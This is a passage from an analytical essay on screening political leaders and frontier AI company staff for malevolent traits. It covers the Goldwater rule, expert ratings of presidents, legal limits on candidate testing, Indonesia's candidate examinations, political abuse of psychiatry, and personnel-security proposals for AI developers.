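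Ginzburg then rewrote many of the replies. He cut remarks that favoured Goldwater, merged letters and added sentences of his own. About 72% of the replies were unsigned, so nobody could easily check who had written them.

Goldwater sued for libel. As a candidate for public office, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the editors knew their statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. The jury awarded him $1 for the harm he suffered and $75,000 to punish Ginzburg and the magazine, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Hugo Black dissented, arguing that the $1 award showed Goldwater had suffered little or no real harm.

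The verdict punished the editors for dishonesty and did not make it illegal for a psychiatrist to say sincerely that a candidate is unfit. The Second Circuit accepted that voters need to know about the mental stability of anyone who might control nuclear weapons.

### What the Goldwater rule forbids

In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater rule. The rule lets psychiatrists explain psychiatric matters to the public in general terms. But according to the text in Appelbaum (2017), *Reflections on the Goldwater Rule*, a psychiatrist may not offer a "professional opinion" about a public figure without examining that person and getting proper authorisation to speak.

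The rule binds only the association's members, who numbered about 37,000 in 2017, and it is not a law. Becker's Hospital Review, citing the news site STAT, reported during Trump's first term that the association had never penalised anyone for breaking it.

In March 2017, the association's ethics committee clarified what counts as a professional opinion. According to MDedge, the guidance covers not only diagnoses but any opinion about a person's emotions, behaviour or speech that draws on psychiatric training. A psychiatrist would therefore break the rule by telling a newspaper that a senator's speech has become disorganised in a way that worries a specialist, even without naming an illness. Telling the newspaper that the senator is perfectly healthy would also break the rule.

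The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule* (2017) presented this as a clarification. Bioethics Today's *A Professional Association's Complicity with Tyranny* called it a radical expansion. The wording of the rule did not change, but members who had understood it as a ban on diagnosis could now say much less.

The American Medical Association tells doctors not to diagnose public figures they have not examined, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*. The American Psychological Association has no separate rule on this, but its president said in 2016 that its general code leads to the same conclusion. The American Psychoanalytic Association is more permissive. A representative said that a member who appeared to diagnose a public figure would be acting unprofessionally but not committing an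 ethical violation, according to Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (2017).

Psychiatrists could still screen a candidate who agreed to be examined and to have the result released. Appelbaum also thinks the rule allows confidential reports to governments, such as profiles of foreign leaders. The rule mainly stops psychiatrists from publishing their own assessments of politicians who have not consented.

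### Whether the expert needs to meet the politician

Appelbaum defends the rule on scientific grounds, arguing that diagnosis involves more than matching behaviour to a list of symptoms. A psychiatrist also has to know what further information to look for and which explanations to rule out. He considers most diagnoses made without an examination, by the psychiatrist or a competent colleague, so prone to error that they are nearly worthless. The association adds that an examination can reveal physical causes. A politician who slurs a speech might be drunk, but might also have had a minor stroke or taken a sleeping pill.

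Critics reply that psychiatrists already diagnose people without interviewing them. In *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, Kroll and Pouncey (2016) give the examples of insurers, expert witnesses and biographers. In *The Goldwater Rule*, Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) call the rule's scientific assumptions dubious. They cite research that questions the validity of unstructured interviews and supports the use of reports by acquaintances and records of a person's life. Lilienfeld told Emory University (2017) that a direct examination is often unnecessary if an assessor has gathered other valid information.

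The critics' argument is more convincing for malevolence than for illness. A brain scan or blood test may settle why someone has become confused, but thirty years of broken promises and threats to staff may reveal more about character than an hour-long interview with someone who lies charmingly. However, Lilienfeld and colleagues rely partly on interviews with family and friends, which a psychiatrist commenting on television seldom has. Most of what the commentator sees is a public performance that aides helped write and journalists selected because it was unusual.

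### Harm, partisanship and the duty to warn

The rule also rests on ethical arguments that would apply even if remote diagnosis were accurate. Goldwater testified that after the poll he never knew whether strangers who smiled at him were being friendly or privately mocking his masculinity. Psychiatrists who use diagnoses as insults may also harm people with mental illnesses, and Appelbaum fears that some people will avoid treatment because they conclude that psychiatry is unscientific or political.

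Some psychiatrists who oppose the rule appeal to a duty to warn. In many US states, a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take steps to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality. These psychiatrists argue that a dangerous president threatens far more people. The comparison is imperfect, because the therapist knows something the victim doesn't, while a psychiatrist watching a president's speeches has the same evidence as everyone else. The psychiatrist can add only an interpretation, and its value depends on how accurate remote assessment is.

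The case of Saddam Hussein shows how hard it is to make an exception for emergencies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the psychiatrist Jerrold Post publicly analysed Saddam's personality because he thought that US policy rested on a mistaken view of Saddam, which could lead to many deaths. Post argued that staying silent would have been unethical. Appelbaum answers that a rule with an exception for psychiatrists who feel strongly "would be no rule at all", since in almost every presidential election some people believe that the country's future is at stake. He thinks Post should have taken his analysis to government agencies instead, and sees no sign that publishing it changed US policy.

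Psychiatrists' silence also has a drawback, because untrained people will comment instead. In 2016, a sports journalist with a degree in communications used Hare's checklist to conclude in a national magazine that a presidential candidate was a psychopath. Appelbaum expects readers to give such articles little weight. That seems optimistic, but a psychiatrist without an interview, records or a second assessor would also be misusing the checklist.

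### The dispute about Donald Trump

The rule was little known outside the profession until Donald Trump ran for president. In November 2016, three psychiatrists wrote to President Obama that they could not diagnose Trump without examining him but thought he should have an impartial medical assessment before taking office. In February 2017, 35 mental health professionals wrote to the New York Times that too much was at stake for them to stay silent (McCarthy, 2017, *Experts debate Trump's mental health in US press*).

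The dispute grew again during his second term. On 23 April 2026, the BMJ Group (2026) announced an opinion article about whether doctors should voice concerns about a president's mental health. In the article, Nicholl and Greenhalgh advise strongly against diagnosing anyone from media reports, according to Medical Independent's *The ethics of public diagnosis* (2026). They would still let doctors express "clinically informed concerns", and they agree with the 2016 letter that an impartial assessment is the right response. Four psychiatrists also wrote to congressional leaders that month, urging them to act, according to Common Dreams' *A Constitutional Emergency* (2026).

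On 30 April, two Democratic senators entered a statement by 36 doctors and other professionals into the Congressional Record (2026). The signatories, who included Kroll and Pouncey, wrote that they had not examined Trump and that a formal diagnosis was not their role. They still called him mentally unfit and urged his removal, citing what they saw as signs of cognitive decline, delusional beliefs and poor self-control.

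As a method of assessment, the statement has several weaknesses. Its list of signs is full of clinical language, so avoiding a formal diagnosis makes less difference than it seems to, and the statement would still count as a professional opinion under the 2017 guidance. The signatories describe themselves as politically diverse, but they are self-selected. *Fact* published how many psychiatrists disagreed with its conclusion, whereas the statement does not report how many professionals declined to sign, how far the signatories agreed before they saw the text, or how often similar judgments have proved correct. Much of the statement also concerns possible illness rather than malevolence, and a leader can have either without the other.

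The rule was still in force in May 2026, when the psychiatrist Timothy Lesaca proposed replacing it in *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence* (Lesaca, 2026). His proposal would keep the ban on remote diagnosis but let psychiatrists interpret well-documented behaviour, such as a lasting pattern of severe impulsivity, provided they cite their evidence and state that they have not examined the person. Lesaca also prefers peer-reviewed panels of experts to individual commentators.

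The panels would be an improvement, but it is hard to describe behaviour without implying an illness. If a panel of psychiatrists announced that a president showed "disinhibition", most newspapers would probably report that doctors thought the president was ill.

### Experts' ratings of US presidents

Psychologists can avoid diagnosis by asking experts to rate a leader's traits on a questionnaire and comparing the scores with the leader's record. Steven Rubenzer and Thomas Faschingbauer did this with US presidents, asking 121 biographers, journalists and other specialists to fill in a long personality questionnaire about presidents they had studied. They asked the experts to describe each man in the five years before he became president, to limit the influence of events in office.

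Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues used these ratings in their 2012 study of 42 presidents, from Washington to George W. Bush. The experts had not filled in a psychopathy test, so the researchers used formulas from earlier research to estimate two sets of psychopathic traits from the answers about ordinary personality:

- Fearless dominance combines boldness, social confidence and a lack of anxiety.
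- Impulsive antisociality combines recklessness, self-centredness and disregard for rules.

They then compared the estimates with historians' ratings of the presidents' performance from separate surveys, and with more objective facts, such as whether members of Congress had introduced resolutions to impeach them. Presidents high in fearless dominance, such as Theodore Roosevelt, got better ratings for overall performance, persuasiveness and handling crises. Most of these links remained after the researchers accounted for intellectual brilliance and other traits. Impulsive antisociality had little relation to rated performance but was linked to impeachment resolutions and to tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates.

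Miller and Lynam argued in a 2012 review that fearless dominance has little to do with psychopathy. A brave and confident person can also be kind, so the results do not mean that callousness makes a good president. As with managers, a test that penalises boldness may reject effective leaders.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism* (Watts, Lilienfeld and colleagues, 2013) applied the same approach to narcissism. Presidents with higher scores for grandiose narcissism, estimated from experts' ratings, did better in rankings of greatness, won more of the popular vote and started more legislation. They were also more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to behave unethically. Lyndon Johnson scored highest. Narcissism marked by insecurity and resentment was not linked to greatness.

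The links in both studies were mostly weak to moderate, and 42 presidents is a small sample. With so few presidents, a correlation has to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant, and if it is exactly 0.30, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.55. The researchers also examined many measures of performance, and about two of every 40 measures with no real link to a trait would appear significant by chance.

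The individual scores are uncertain too. Only about three experts rated each president. If they agreed about as well as ordinary acquaintances do (a correlation of 0.30 to 0.45 between two raters), the average of three ratings would have a reliability of only 0.56 to 0.71. Even at 0.70, the margin of error on one president's score would be about one standard deviation in either direction. A president who scored one standard deviation above average might really be average, or two standard deviations above.

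### Hindsight

A biographer judging how bold Franklin Roosevelt was in 1930 knows that he later won four presidential elections and led the country through most of the Second World War, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. Using a separate group of historians to judge presidential performance does not remove the problem, because they know his reputation too.

Suppose presidents' reputations correlate at 0.5 with experts' ratings of their boldness and at 0.8 with historians' ratings of their performance. Even if boldness had no effect on performance, the two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40, which would be statistically significant in a study of 42 presidents.

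Objective outcomes such as impeachment resolutions are a better test, since historians' opinions cannot change them. But knowing these outcomes can still bias the personality ratings. An expert who knows that Congress tried to impeach a president may remember more of his earlier dishonesty. Researchers could reduce this bias by giving raters letters and other documents from before the presidency, with names and other identifying details removed. This would be difficult for famous presidents, because many specialists would recognise the author.

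Ratings made before a leader takes office would be even more useful. If experts had rated every major candidate since 1960 during the campaign, researchers could now check whether those ratings predicted abuses of power. They would also have ratings of the losing candidates, whom studies of presidents leave out, although they couldn't observe how those candidates would have governed.

### Surveys of candidates around the world

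The political scientist Alessandro Nai has come closer to this design. Since 2016, he and his colleagues have surveyed scholars of politics and elections shortly after national elections in many countries. The experts rate the main candidates using short questionnaires that cover five broad personality traits and the dark triad, but not sadism.

*The personality of populists* (Nai and Martínez i Coma, 2019) used ratings of 152 candidates in 73 elections and classed 33 of them as populists. Experts rated the populists higher than other candidates in extraversion and all three dark traits, and lower in agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) found that experts also gave autocrats darker profiles than other leaders, which fits Althaus and Baumann's concern about who gains power in autocracies.

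Because these scholars answer soon after the vote, later events cannot explain their ratings of a newcomer. But they have just watched the campaign and know who won. Autocrats running for re-election usually have long records of repression, so a high psychopathy score may only summarise what the expert already knows about how they rule. An expert who sees a candidate insult opponents on television may also rate the candidate as both populist and disagreeable. Those ratings would then describe a campaign style, which the candidate may have adopted to win votes.

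A dozen or more experts can produce a much more reliable average rating than three, but they often rely on the same newspapers and broadcasts. Few have worked for the candidate or know someone who has, so they may all share the same mistaken impression.

### The raters' own politics

Political scientists in many countries lean to the left, as do the experts in Nai's surveys on average. Suppose a left-wing and a right-wing candidate are equally narcissistic, but experts rate the narcissism of candidates they oppose half a point too high and that of candidates they support half a point too low. If 80% of the experts are on the left, the right-wing candidate's average will be 0.3 points too high (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) and the left-wing candidate's 0.3 points too low, so readers will see a gap of 0.6 points. Surveying 1,000 experts instead of 20 would not shrink the gap if the political mix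 stayed the same.

After Nai and Jürgen Maier published experts' ratings of the two main candidates in the 2016 US election, Wright and Tomlinson (2018) tested for this kind of bias and found that people's ratings of the candidates depended on their own political views. Nai and his colleagues have checked whether experts' left–right positions explain their ratings, and generally report only a modest influence. Both results may be correct, because experts may be less partisan than the public or may share biases that a left–right scale does not capture.

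When a candidate's supporters and opponents disagree about the candidate's character, the disagreement does not show which group is wrong. Supporters may overlook cruelty that opponents see clearly. A better check is to ask both groups about specific conduct, such as whether the candidate publicly mocked a disabled person or dismissed an official for refusing to break the law. If they agree about the events but still disagree about the candidate's character, the dispute is at least partly about values or interpretation.

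### What ratings could offer voters

A panel with equal numbers of experts from the left and the right could publish ratings of every major candidate before an election. It could report each side's average separately, with a margin of error and the evidence behind the scores. If experts who planned to vote for a candidate still rated that candidate as exceptionally vindictive, voters would have good reason to pay attention. Individual commentators rarely provide this kind of comparison, because most discuss only the politician who worries them.

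Such ratings could not show that a particular candidate is a psychopath or will abuse power. Even a true correlation of 0.30 between a trait and performance would leave 91% of the variance in performance unexplained. The ratings would be least accurate for patient deceivers, who can hide their cruelty from the public.

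## Who could screen candidates for political office

Anyone can publish ratings of a politician, but making candidates take a test, or barring those who fail from office, requires legal or political power. Legislatures, parties, voters and medical commissions each have some of that power. Governments that already examine or vet candidates mostly look for illness or disloyalty, and some have used the process against opponents.

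### Proposals and public support

In *Psychopathy screening for public leadership*, Boddy (2016) tried to reopen the debate about testing would-be public leaders for psychopathy, and acknowledged that researchers disagree about it. He uses historical and corporate examples to argue that psychopathic leaders make a good first impression and then do disastrous harm. Like Althaus and Baumann's list of dictators, these examples are drawn from known disasters, so they cannot show how many good leaders a test would reject.

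The Conversation's *How to stop psychopaths and narcissists from winning positions of power* proposes that the screening Boddy recommends for companies also be used in politics. The Georgia Straight's *Psychopathic politicians can be exposed before their names get on the ballot* asks whether the law should require a test for anyone who might lead a major party, and claims that science already makes such a test possible. The evidence on questionnaires, interviews and brain scans does not support that claim when candidates have a reason to lie.

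Clare Diane Harris cites a review of nonprofit scandals which found that researchers have studied only organisation-level ways to prevent misconduct, such as audits. She wants more research on dangerous individuals, but accepts that the public and politicians may be less willing to support it. Surveys about psychopathy tests for politicians are hard to find. In a 2023 Fox News poll, about three quarters of US voters favoured mental competency tests for politicians over 75. Those tests look for failing memory and reasoning, but a ruthless person's memory and reasoning may be sound.

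### Legislatures

In 1967, the US House of Representatives refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell Jr., whom New York voters had just re-elected, after a committee found that he had misused public funds. The House relied on a clause in the Constitution that makes each chamber the judge of its members' qualifications.

In *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a chamber of Congress may check only the qualifications listed in the Constitution. A representative must be at least 25, have been a citizen for seven years and live in the state. The Court drew on the debates of 1787, in which James Madison warned that a strong faction could invent qualifications to keep out supporters of a weaker one. The House can still expel a member, but only by a two-thirds vote.

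*U.S. Term Limits v. Thornton* (1995) extended this reasoning to the states. Arkansas voters had amended the state constitution to keep long-serving members of Congress off the ballot, although people could still write in their names. The Court held, five to four, that neither Congress nor a state may add qualifications for Congress without amending the US Constitution. The dissenters thought the listed qualifications were a minimum and that the people of a state could add to them.

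The reasoning in both cases probably applies to the presidency too, although neither case concerned it. The Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and a US resident for 14 years. A law that barred people with high psychopathy scores would add a fourth condition.

Even a law that only made candidates publish their results might fail. In 2019, California required presidential candidates to release five years of tax returns before they could appear on its primary ballot. A federal judge blocked the law, partly because he thought it added a qualification for office, and the state Supreme Court then struck it down under the state constitution. A compulsory test would therefore probably need a constitutional amendment, which requires approval by two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states.

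States have more freedom to set requirements for their own offices than for federal ones. But when Georgia required candidates for governor and other state posts to pass a drug test, the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Chandler v. Miller* (1997) as an unreasonable search. Georgia had no evidence of a drug problem among its officials. A state that required brain scans would probably face the same objection, and would struggle to show that the scans could identify malevolent politicians.

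### Parties

Parties can be more selective than legislatures, because a candidate they turn down can still run without them. In Britain, candidates need a certificate from a party's nominating officer to use its name on the ballot, so the national party can veto anyone. The Conservative Party also assesses would-be candidates through a process that an occupational psychologist helped design. A party like this could interview applicants' former staff without a new election law.

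In parliamentary systems, a party's members of parliament also have a large role in choosing and removing its leader. They have often worked with the contenders for years, so they may know who bullies staff or breaks promises. But they may hope for jobs from the winner. A leader who controls vetting can use it to block critics as "unsuitable".

In the United States, voters choose most nominees in primary elections, and party officials usually cannot deny the nomination to the winner. Officials sometimes have more control over who may compete. In 1992, Republican leaders in Georgia kept David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, off their presidential primary ballot, and a federal appeals court later upheld the decision. Duke had little support among party leaders. Officials would find it much harder to exclude a popular candidate whose supporters could vote them out of their posts.

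### Voters

Most US presidents since Richard Nixon have published tax returns, although no law requires it. Candidates could also publish personality assessments voluntarily. In 1999, John McCain's campaign let reporters see about 1,500 pages of his medical and psychiatric records, to answer rumours that his years as a prisoner of war had left him unstable.

If several candidates published good screening results, voters might become suspicious of a rival who refused. But this pressure may be weak, since Donald Trump won the 2016 US presidential election without releasing his tax returns.

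Candidates could also take a test several times in private and publish only a pass. A test with 90% sensitivity passes a malevolent person 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, a malevolent candidate who takes it seven times has a 52% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁷). To prevent this, candidates would have to register each test in advance and agree to publish the result whatever it was.

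Disclosure can also harm people who are not malevolent. In 1972, Senator Thomas Eagleton gave up the Democratic nomination for vice president after 18 days because the public learned that he had received electric shock treatment for depression.

Outside groups can assess politicians without their cooperation, and chatbots have made this easy. In February 2025, the blog Positive Peace Edits asked ChatGPT to rate 40 leaders from 1 to 5 on 14 characteristics, including sadism and paranoia, based on what people knew before each leader took power. The blog reports a moderate to high relationship between the ratings and whether the leaders later started conflicts. However, ChatGPT's training data describe what these leaders did in office, so its ratings have the same hindsight problem as historians' ratings of presidents. The method also missed a leader who went on to commit devastating violence,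 as the blog acknowledges.

### Removing a president who is unfit

Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a US president unable to do the job. The vice president takes over at once. If the president disputes the declaration, the vice president and cabinet have four days to repeat it. Congress must then decide within 21 days, and the vice president stays in charge only if two thirds of each chamber agree. Removal by impeachment also needs two thirds of the Senate, but only a simple majority of the House.

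Nobody has ever used section 4 of the US Constitution's Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to do the job. Its drafters were mainly thinking of illness and injury, and a cruel president may still be able to do the job.

Congress can also create another body to act with the vice president in place of the cabinet. It has not done so since the amendment took effect in 1967, according to *Ranking Member Raskin Introduces Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity*, from the office of Rep. Jamie Raskin. Raskin, a Democrat, proposed such a body in 2017 and 2020, but neither bill became law. He tried again in April 2026, with 50 Democratic cosponsors.

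The U.S. House of Representatives bill *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026) would create a 17-member commission. Each party's leader in each chamber would appoint two doctors, one of them a psychiatrist. The leaders of each party would also choose four former senior officials, and these 16 members would elect a chair. If Congress ordered an examination of the president, the commission would have 72 hours to carry it out and another 72 hours to report. It would have to take into account any refusal by the president to cooperate.

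The equal numbers protect against partisan control only if both parties appoint members. If one party refused, the commission would consist of the other party's choices. Even then, the commission could not remove a president without the vice president's agreement. congress.wiki's *Commission on Presidential Capacity to Discharge the Powers and Duties* (2026) warns that the deadlines could lead to rushed assessments and that the bill would reduce presidents' medical privacy.

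A malevolent president would probably pass. The bill covers mental illness and "any other condition or contingency" only if the president lacks the understanding or capacity to do the job, and a patient, calculating person has both.

The bill went to two House committees on 14 April, according to wtfvote.us's *To establish the Commission on Presidential Capacity* (2026), and congress.wiki listed no further progress as of early May. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

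### Indonesia's examinations

Indonesia's constitution requires presidents to be mentally and physically capable. Since 2004, the country's election commission, the KPU, has made candidates for president and vice president pass a medical examination that covers mental health.

The National Election Commission's *Technical Guidance for the Evaluation of the Mental and Physical Competence* (2004) set out about seven hours of tests, including an hour of psychiatric interviews and 90 minutes for the MMPI, the personality inventory in the *Karraker* case. Candidates failed if doctors found any listed disability, such as psychosis, serious neurosis or a "personality complex", or if their corrected distance vision was worse than 6/18 (seeing at six metres what most people can see at 18). *Fitness tests for candidates in Jakarta* (Go, 2004) reported that the team had 60 doctors and that the commission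 would release only whether each candidate passed or failed.

That year, the commission excluded Abdurrahman Wahid, a former president who had had two strokes and was nearly blind. It cited his poor vision in particular, according to the Jakarta Post's *Gus Dur rejects peaceful settlement* (2004), so the case provides little evidence about screening for character. Wahid's supporters claimed that the tests were meant to stop him. The commission had issued the technical rules on 22 April, only four days before the examinations began, which made the claim more plausible but did not prove it.

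Indonesia's two highest courts rejected Wahid's challenges, according to Agence France Presse's *Gus Dur loses appeal against health ruling* (2004). Wahid then sued for nearly $110 million. In VOA's *Indonesia's Wahid Files Lawsuit Over Election Disqualification* (2004), Hadi Soesastro, the head of a Jakarta research centre, argued that the commission should have let voters decide, since they already knew Wahid from his time in office. An election supervisory committee also said the examination rule did not follow the country's health law, APSN (2004) reported.

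The rules for the 2024 election cover personality more broadly. Under the KPU's *Pedoman Teknis Pemeriksaan Kesehatan Bakal Calon Presiden dan Wakil Presiden* (2023), the commission chooses a hospital, whose director picks the examiners. The examiners may not belong to a party or be a candidate's own doctors. Their verdict is final, and candidates cannot use an outside examination to contradict it.

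The commission amended these rules on 19 October 2023, the day the first candidates registered. The KPU's *Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1387 Tahun 2023* (2023) added psychiatrists to a mental health team that had consisted only of psychologists. It allows four and a half hours for interviews and psychological tests. The disorders it lists include a "potential personality disorder", meaning a lasting and inflexible pattern of behaviour that would cause serious problems at work or in social life if the person came under stress. The definition has no cut-off score and could describe a stubborn politician as well as a vindictive one.

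All six candidates for president and vice-president of Indonesia passed their medical examinations, and the election commission's chairman gave no details of their health, according to Tempo's *KPU Declares Running Presidential Candidates Pass Medical Check Up*. The examinations took place at an army hospital, although one candidate was the serving defence minister. The commission did not invite the Indonesian Doctors' Association this time, though it had helped with earlier elections. The association's chairman asked what standards the examiners would use, according to VOI's *IDI*. VOI's *PB IDI Reminds Health Checks For Presidential And Vice Presidential Candidates* (2023) reports the association's view that the examinations must be independent.

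Secrecy has also caused problems in local elections. After a district election in Central Mamberamo, petitioners told the Constitutional Court that one candidate had not met the health requirements. Election supervisors had asked the local commission for his documents, never received them and dropped the matter, according to MKRI's *Central Mamberamo KPU* (2025).

### How governments have used fitness tests against opponents

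Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness that did not require hallucinations or other obvious symptoms. They could classify a persistent wish to reform society as a delusion. This allowed the authorities to lock critics in psychiatric hospitals and dismiss their views as signs of illness.

Pyotr Grigorenko, a former general, campaigned for the rights of the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported. In 1969, psychiatrists in Tashkent examined him and found him sane. The authorities then sent him to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, whose psychiatrists declared him insane, and he remained confined until 1974. Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist who had secretly helped write a report finding Grigorenko sane, received a seven-year labour camp sentence in 1972. American psychiatrists examined Grigorenko in 1979 and found no mental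 illness.

Iran has vetted candidates without using psychiatry. Its constitution requires a president to have a good record, trustworthiness and piety, among other things, and the Guardian Council, a body of 12 clerics and lawyers, decides who qualifies. In 2021, 592 people registered to run for president and the council approved seven. It rejected Ali Larijani, who had been speaker of parliament for 12 years. In 2013, it rejected a former president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani. The council can exclude almost anyone under criteria as vague as "trustworthiness", even though they sound reasonable for a leader.

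### Safeguards, and who would keep them in place

Independent examiners, published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. The Indonesian rules and the US bill each provide some of this protection.

| Safeguard | Indonesia, 2024 election | US commission bill |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of examiners | Director of a hospital that the election commission chose | Equal numbers from each party's leaders |
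| Criteria | Published, but amended as registration began | Broad grounds, written into law |
| Challenge to the result | No outside medical evidence | President can dispute it before Congress |
| Publication | Fit or unfit | Report to the leaders of both chambers |

Criteria need to be specific and in force well before anyone knows who will run. A right of appeal matters because even a good test would often exclude harmless candidates. If all six of Indonesia's candidates had been harmless, a test with 90% specificity would have had a 47% chance of failing at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁶). Appeal judges would need to hear from examiners the candidate chose, and those examiners would need protection from punishment. In Grigorenko's case, the authorities ignored the first opinion and found psychiatrists who would give a different one.

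A malevolent incumbent would have good reason to weaken these safeguards, and might keep the tests to use against challengers. They could appoint loyal examiners as posts became vacant, or add a vague disorder to the criteria. Under Iran's constitution, the supreme leader chooses half of the Guardian Council. The council vets candidates for the Assembly of Experts, which is supposed to supervise the leader and can dismiss him.

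Long fixed terms for examiners, a guaranteed share of seats for the opposition, and appeals to independent courts would slow a takeover of the screening body. But a ruler who could defeat the courts could also ignore their decisions about the tests. The countries best able to protect a screening body are therefore those where courts and elections already restrain malevolent leaders most.

A body that could only publish its findings would be less dangerous than one that could keep candidates off the ballot, because voters who distrusted the examiners could ignore the report and elect the candidate anyway. A ruler could still use the reports to smear opponents.

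## Proposals to vet the people who build frontier AI

A private company can vet its leaders and staff without a constitutional change. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already vet some of their employees. As of late 2026, this vetting is mostly voluntary and mainly meant to catch spies and thieves. A few writers want to extend it to malevolent traits, but they have not settled who would test the companies' leaders.

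### Washington's offer of help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in early June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. Their support may include threat intelligence, simulated attacks and help with vetting personnel. For example, an agency might know that an applicant's former employer is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which a company could hardly discover alone. The memorandum does not specify what the vetting should look for.

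The 120 days ran out in early October. Public details of any vetting partnership are hard to find, although agencies may have reasons to keep one quiet. The most visible agreement since the memorandum, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, calls for controls that do not involve vetting people. Six companies signed it on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), its four layers of control over frontier models are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

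The accord creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Two months later, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged the federal government to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

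### Five levels of sensitivity

The most detailed vetting plan for AI companies is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft that the SL5 Task Force published in the spring. The task force is a non-profit group that works with the companies' security staff and with government specialists. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that RAND researchers defined in 2024. Security at this level could plausibly stop the most capable states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

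Under the draft, a company gives every post a sensitivity level based on what its holder can access. Level 1 covers ordinary corporate access, level 5 covers the custodians of the model weights, and obligations grow stricter with each level. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire for security clearances, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use.

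| Level | Vetting | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Questionnaire and background checks | Confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| 3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The same, plus interviews with the person and referees | Notice of travel; a second person's approval for critical operations |
| 5 | The same as level 4 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

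The company would repeat the vetting every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, or sooner if someone changes jobs or monitoring reveals a warning sign. It would also monitor people more closely at higher levels, from occasional criminal-record checks to closely observing what custodians do on the most sensitive systems.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough, because a company cannot search intelligence files and a well-funded spy agency can give its recruit a convincing history. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a web version of the standard, says companies could either rely on government investigators under a formal partnership or run the five-level system themselves. Using government investigators gives the strongest assurance but may need a new law. Ordinary security clearances would not easily solve the problem, because applicants must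 need access to classified information and most AI research is not classified.

The draft is a voluntary plan for companies. Its acknowledgments list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI but state that a listing does not imply endorsement. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the aim as letting US companies reach Security Level 5 within three to six months of deciding to do so, and acknowledges that current best practice falls short of it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to close the gap that includes personnel security.

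### Matching the check to the access

Just Security's proposal to scale vetting to a person's level of access grew out of a dispute about foreign staff. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. It also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A blanket ban on foreign staff would seriously harm the industry, since roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

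The article recommends adapting the plans that defence and semiconductor companies have long used to control access to sensitive technology:

- For most employees, a company would check immigration status and government watch lists.
- For people who use unreleased models or test them for help with weapons or hacking, it would also look at regular travel to certain countries, contacts with their governments, and business or financial ties.
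- For the few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards, it would use a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from those for security clearances.

The company would also log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, because a powerful model can produce sensitive information that no file contains. These logs could also reveal some malevolent conduct, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan the blackmail of a colleague, but only if someone independent of that employee read them.

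Just Security suggests that the government could withhold secret intelligence and send companies only a recommendation about access, which would avoid some of California's disclosure rules. That arrangement would be hard to audit. If an agency advised against an engineer and gave no reason, neither the company nor the engineer could tell whether the agency had found a link to a foreign spy service or disliked the engineer's politics.

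### What the companies say they do

AI companies publish little about how they vet staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has also recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs monitoring internal risks. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI agent runs its corporate security. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

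Anthropic stated in a securities filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states or competitors could pressure staff after they join. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, October 2026) reported that researchers saw an alleged attempt to record conversations at OpenAI as a reason for tighter limits on what employees can access.

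These statements do not reveal how many applicants the companies reject, on what grounds, or whether anyone vets the chief executive, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the vetting is.

### Spies and would-be tyrants

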